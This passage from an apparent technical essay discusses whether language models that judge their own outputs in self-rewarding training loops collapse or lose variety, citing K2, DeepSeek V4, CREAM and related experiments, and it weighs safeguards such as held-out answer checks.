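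Guo (2025), summarising K2's training, writes that the critic evaluates subjective qualities only after it has proved reliable on objective tasks. Problems with known answers are meant to keep the critic reliable so that it can be used where no answer key exists.

Whether training a judge on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, helps prevent collapse depends on how much of the skill transfers to other tasks. Checking a program and comparing two essays both require careful reading, so practice at one may help with the other. But a judge can be right about every program and still prefer long essays, since nothing in the programming tasks would correct that preference. A judge's accuracy alone does not predict training results, which also suggests that passing an objective test is not enough.

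DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, seems to have gone further with its V4 models in 2026. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on the system, the policy itself serves as the reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, and training improves its writing and judging together. Yuan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement at a much smaller scale. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services and so has an interest in the matter, says the method reduces the need for human annotation but still requires rubric-guided evaluation data.

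Besides self-judging, DeepSeek describes training separate experts for different domains and then combining them in a single model, which learns from the experts' feedback on its outputs. Separate experts could keep progress in one domain from erasing skills in another, but they would not necessarily preserve different ways of answering the same question, because a domain with one expert still has only one source of preferences.

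These systems show that developers consider self-judging useful enough to include in expensive training runs. They are weaker evidence about collapse, because each run combines self-judging with checkable tasks, rubrics and much else. Good performance from the whole system does not show what would have happened with self-judging alone.

### Whether a few rounds need more

Those who favour closed loops can reply that practical systems already have enough outside input. People write the seed data and the judging rubric, and the prompts usually come from people or a separate model. Collapse after hundreds of rounds hardly matters if a developer plans to run three and keep the best checkpoint. The benefits also seem to come early, since the gains from DICE and length-controlled self-rewarding had stopped or nearly stopped after three rounds.

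The RSPO comparison gives this reply some support: responses under SPPO became only slightly more alike between the first round and the third. If that is typical, a short loop may lose little variety after its first round. But the preferences came from PairRM, a separate model, and no comparable round-by-round measurements exist for a model that judges itself.

Each existing anchor also has a weakness. Varied prompts keep a model working on many subjects but do not stop it from giving one kind of answer to each. Seed data shape the starting model but have no further influence unless the developer mixes them in again. A rubric's wording stays fixed, but the model's interpretation of it can change, as the judge's rising scores in the meta-rewarding experiment showed.

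Some loops have failed within the number of rounds claimed to be safe. In the CREAM experiments, ordinary self-rewarding had lowered Llama 3's accuracy by the third round, and the majority-vote training that Shafayat and colleagues ran on DAPO collapsed within one pass through the problems. The outside input from the prompts and the starting model's training did not prevent either failure.

A developer could have stopped both runs in time by testing the models on a few hundred problems with known answers. This safeguard takes little effort and makes the case for short loops much stronger, but it is still an outside input, even though it never enters the training data. Yuan and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues also relied on outside help to choose checkpoints. An accuracy test would not detect that a model had stopped producing some equally good answers, so the developer would also need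 to compare the variety of its responses with that of the starting model.

Limiting the number of rounds works only if the next model doesn't inherit the effects of earlier rounds. If a developer trains a model for three rounds and then uses its responses as seed data for the next model, some of the narrowing carries over. The developer could avoid this by starting each run from a model that has not learned from those responses, or by mixing in older, more varied data.
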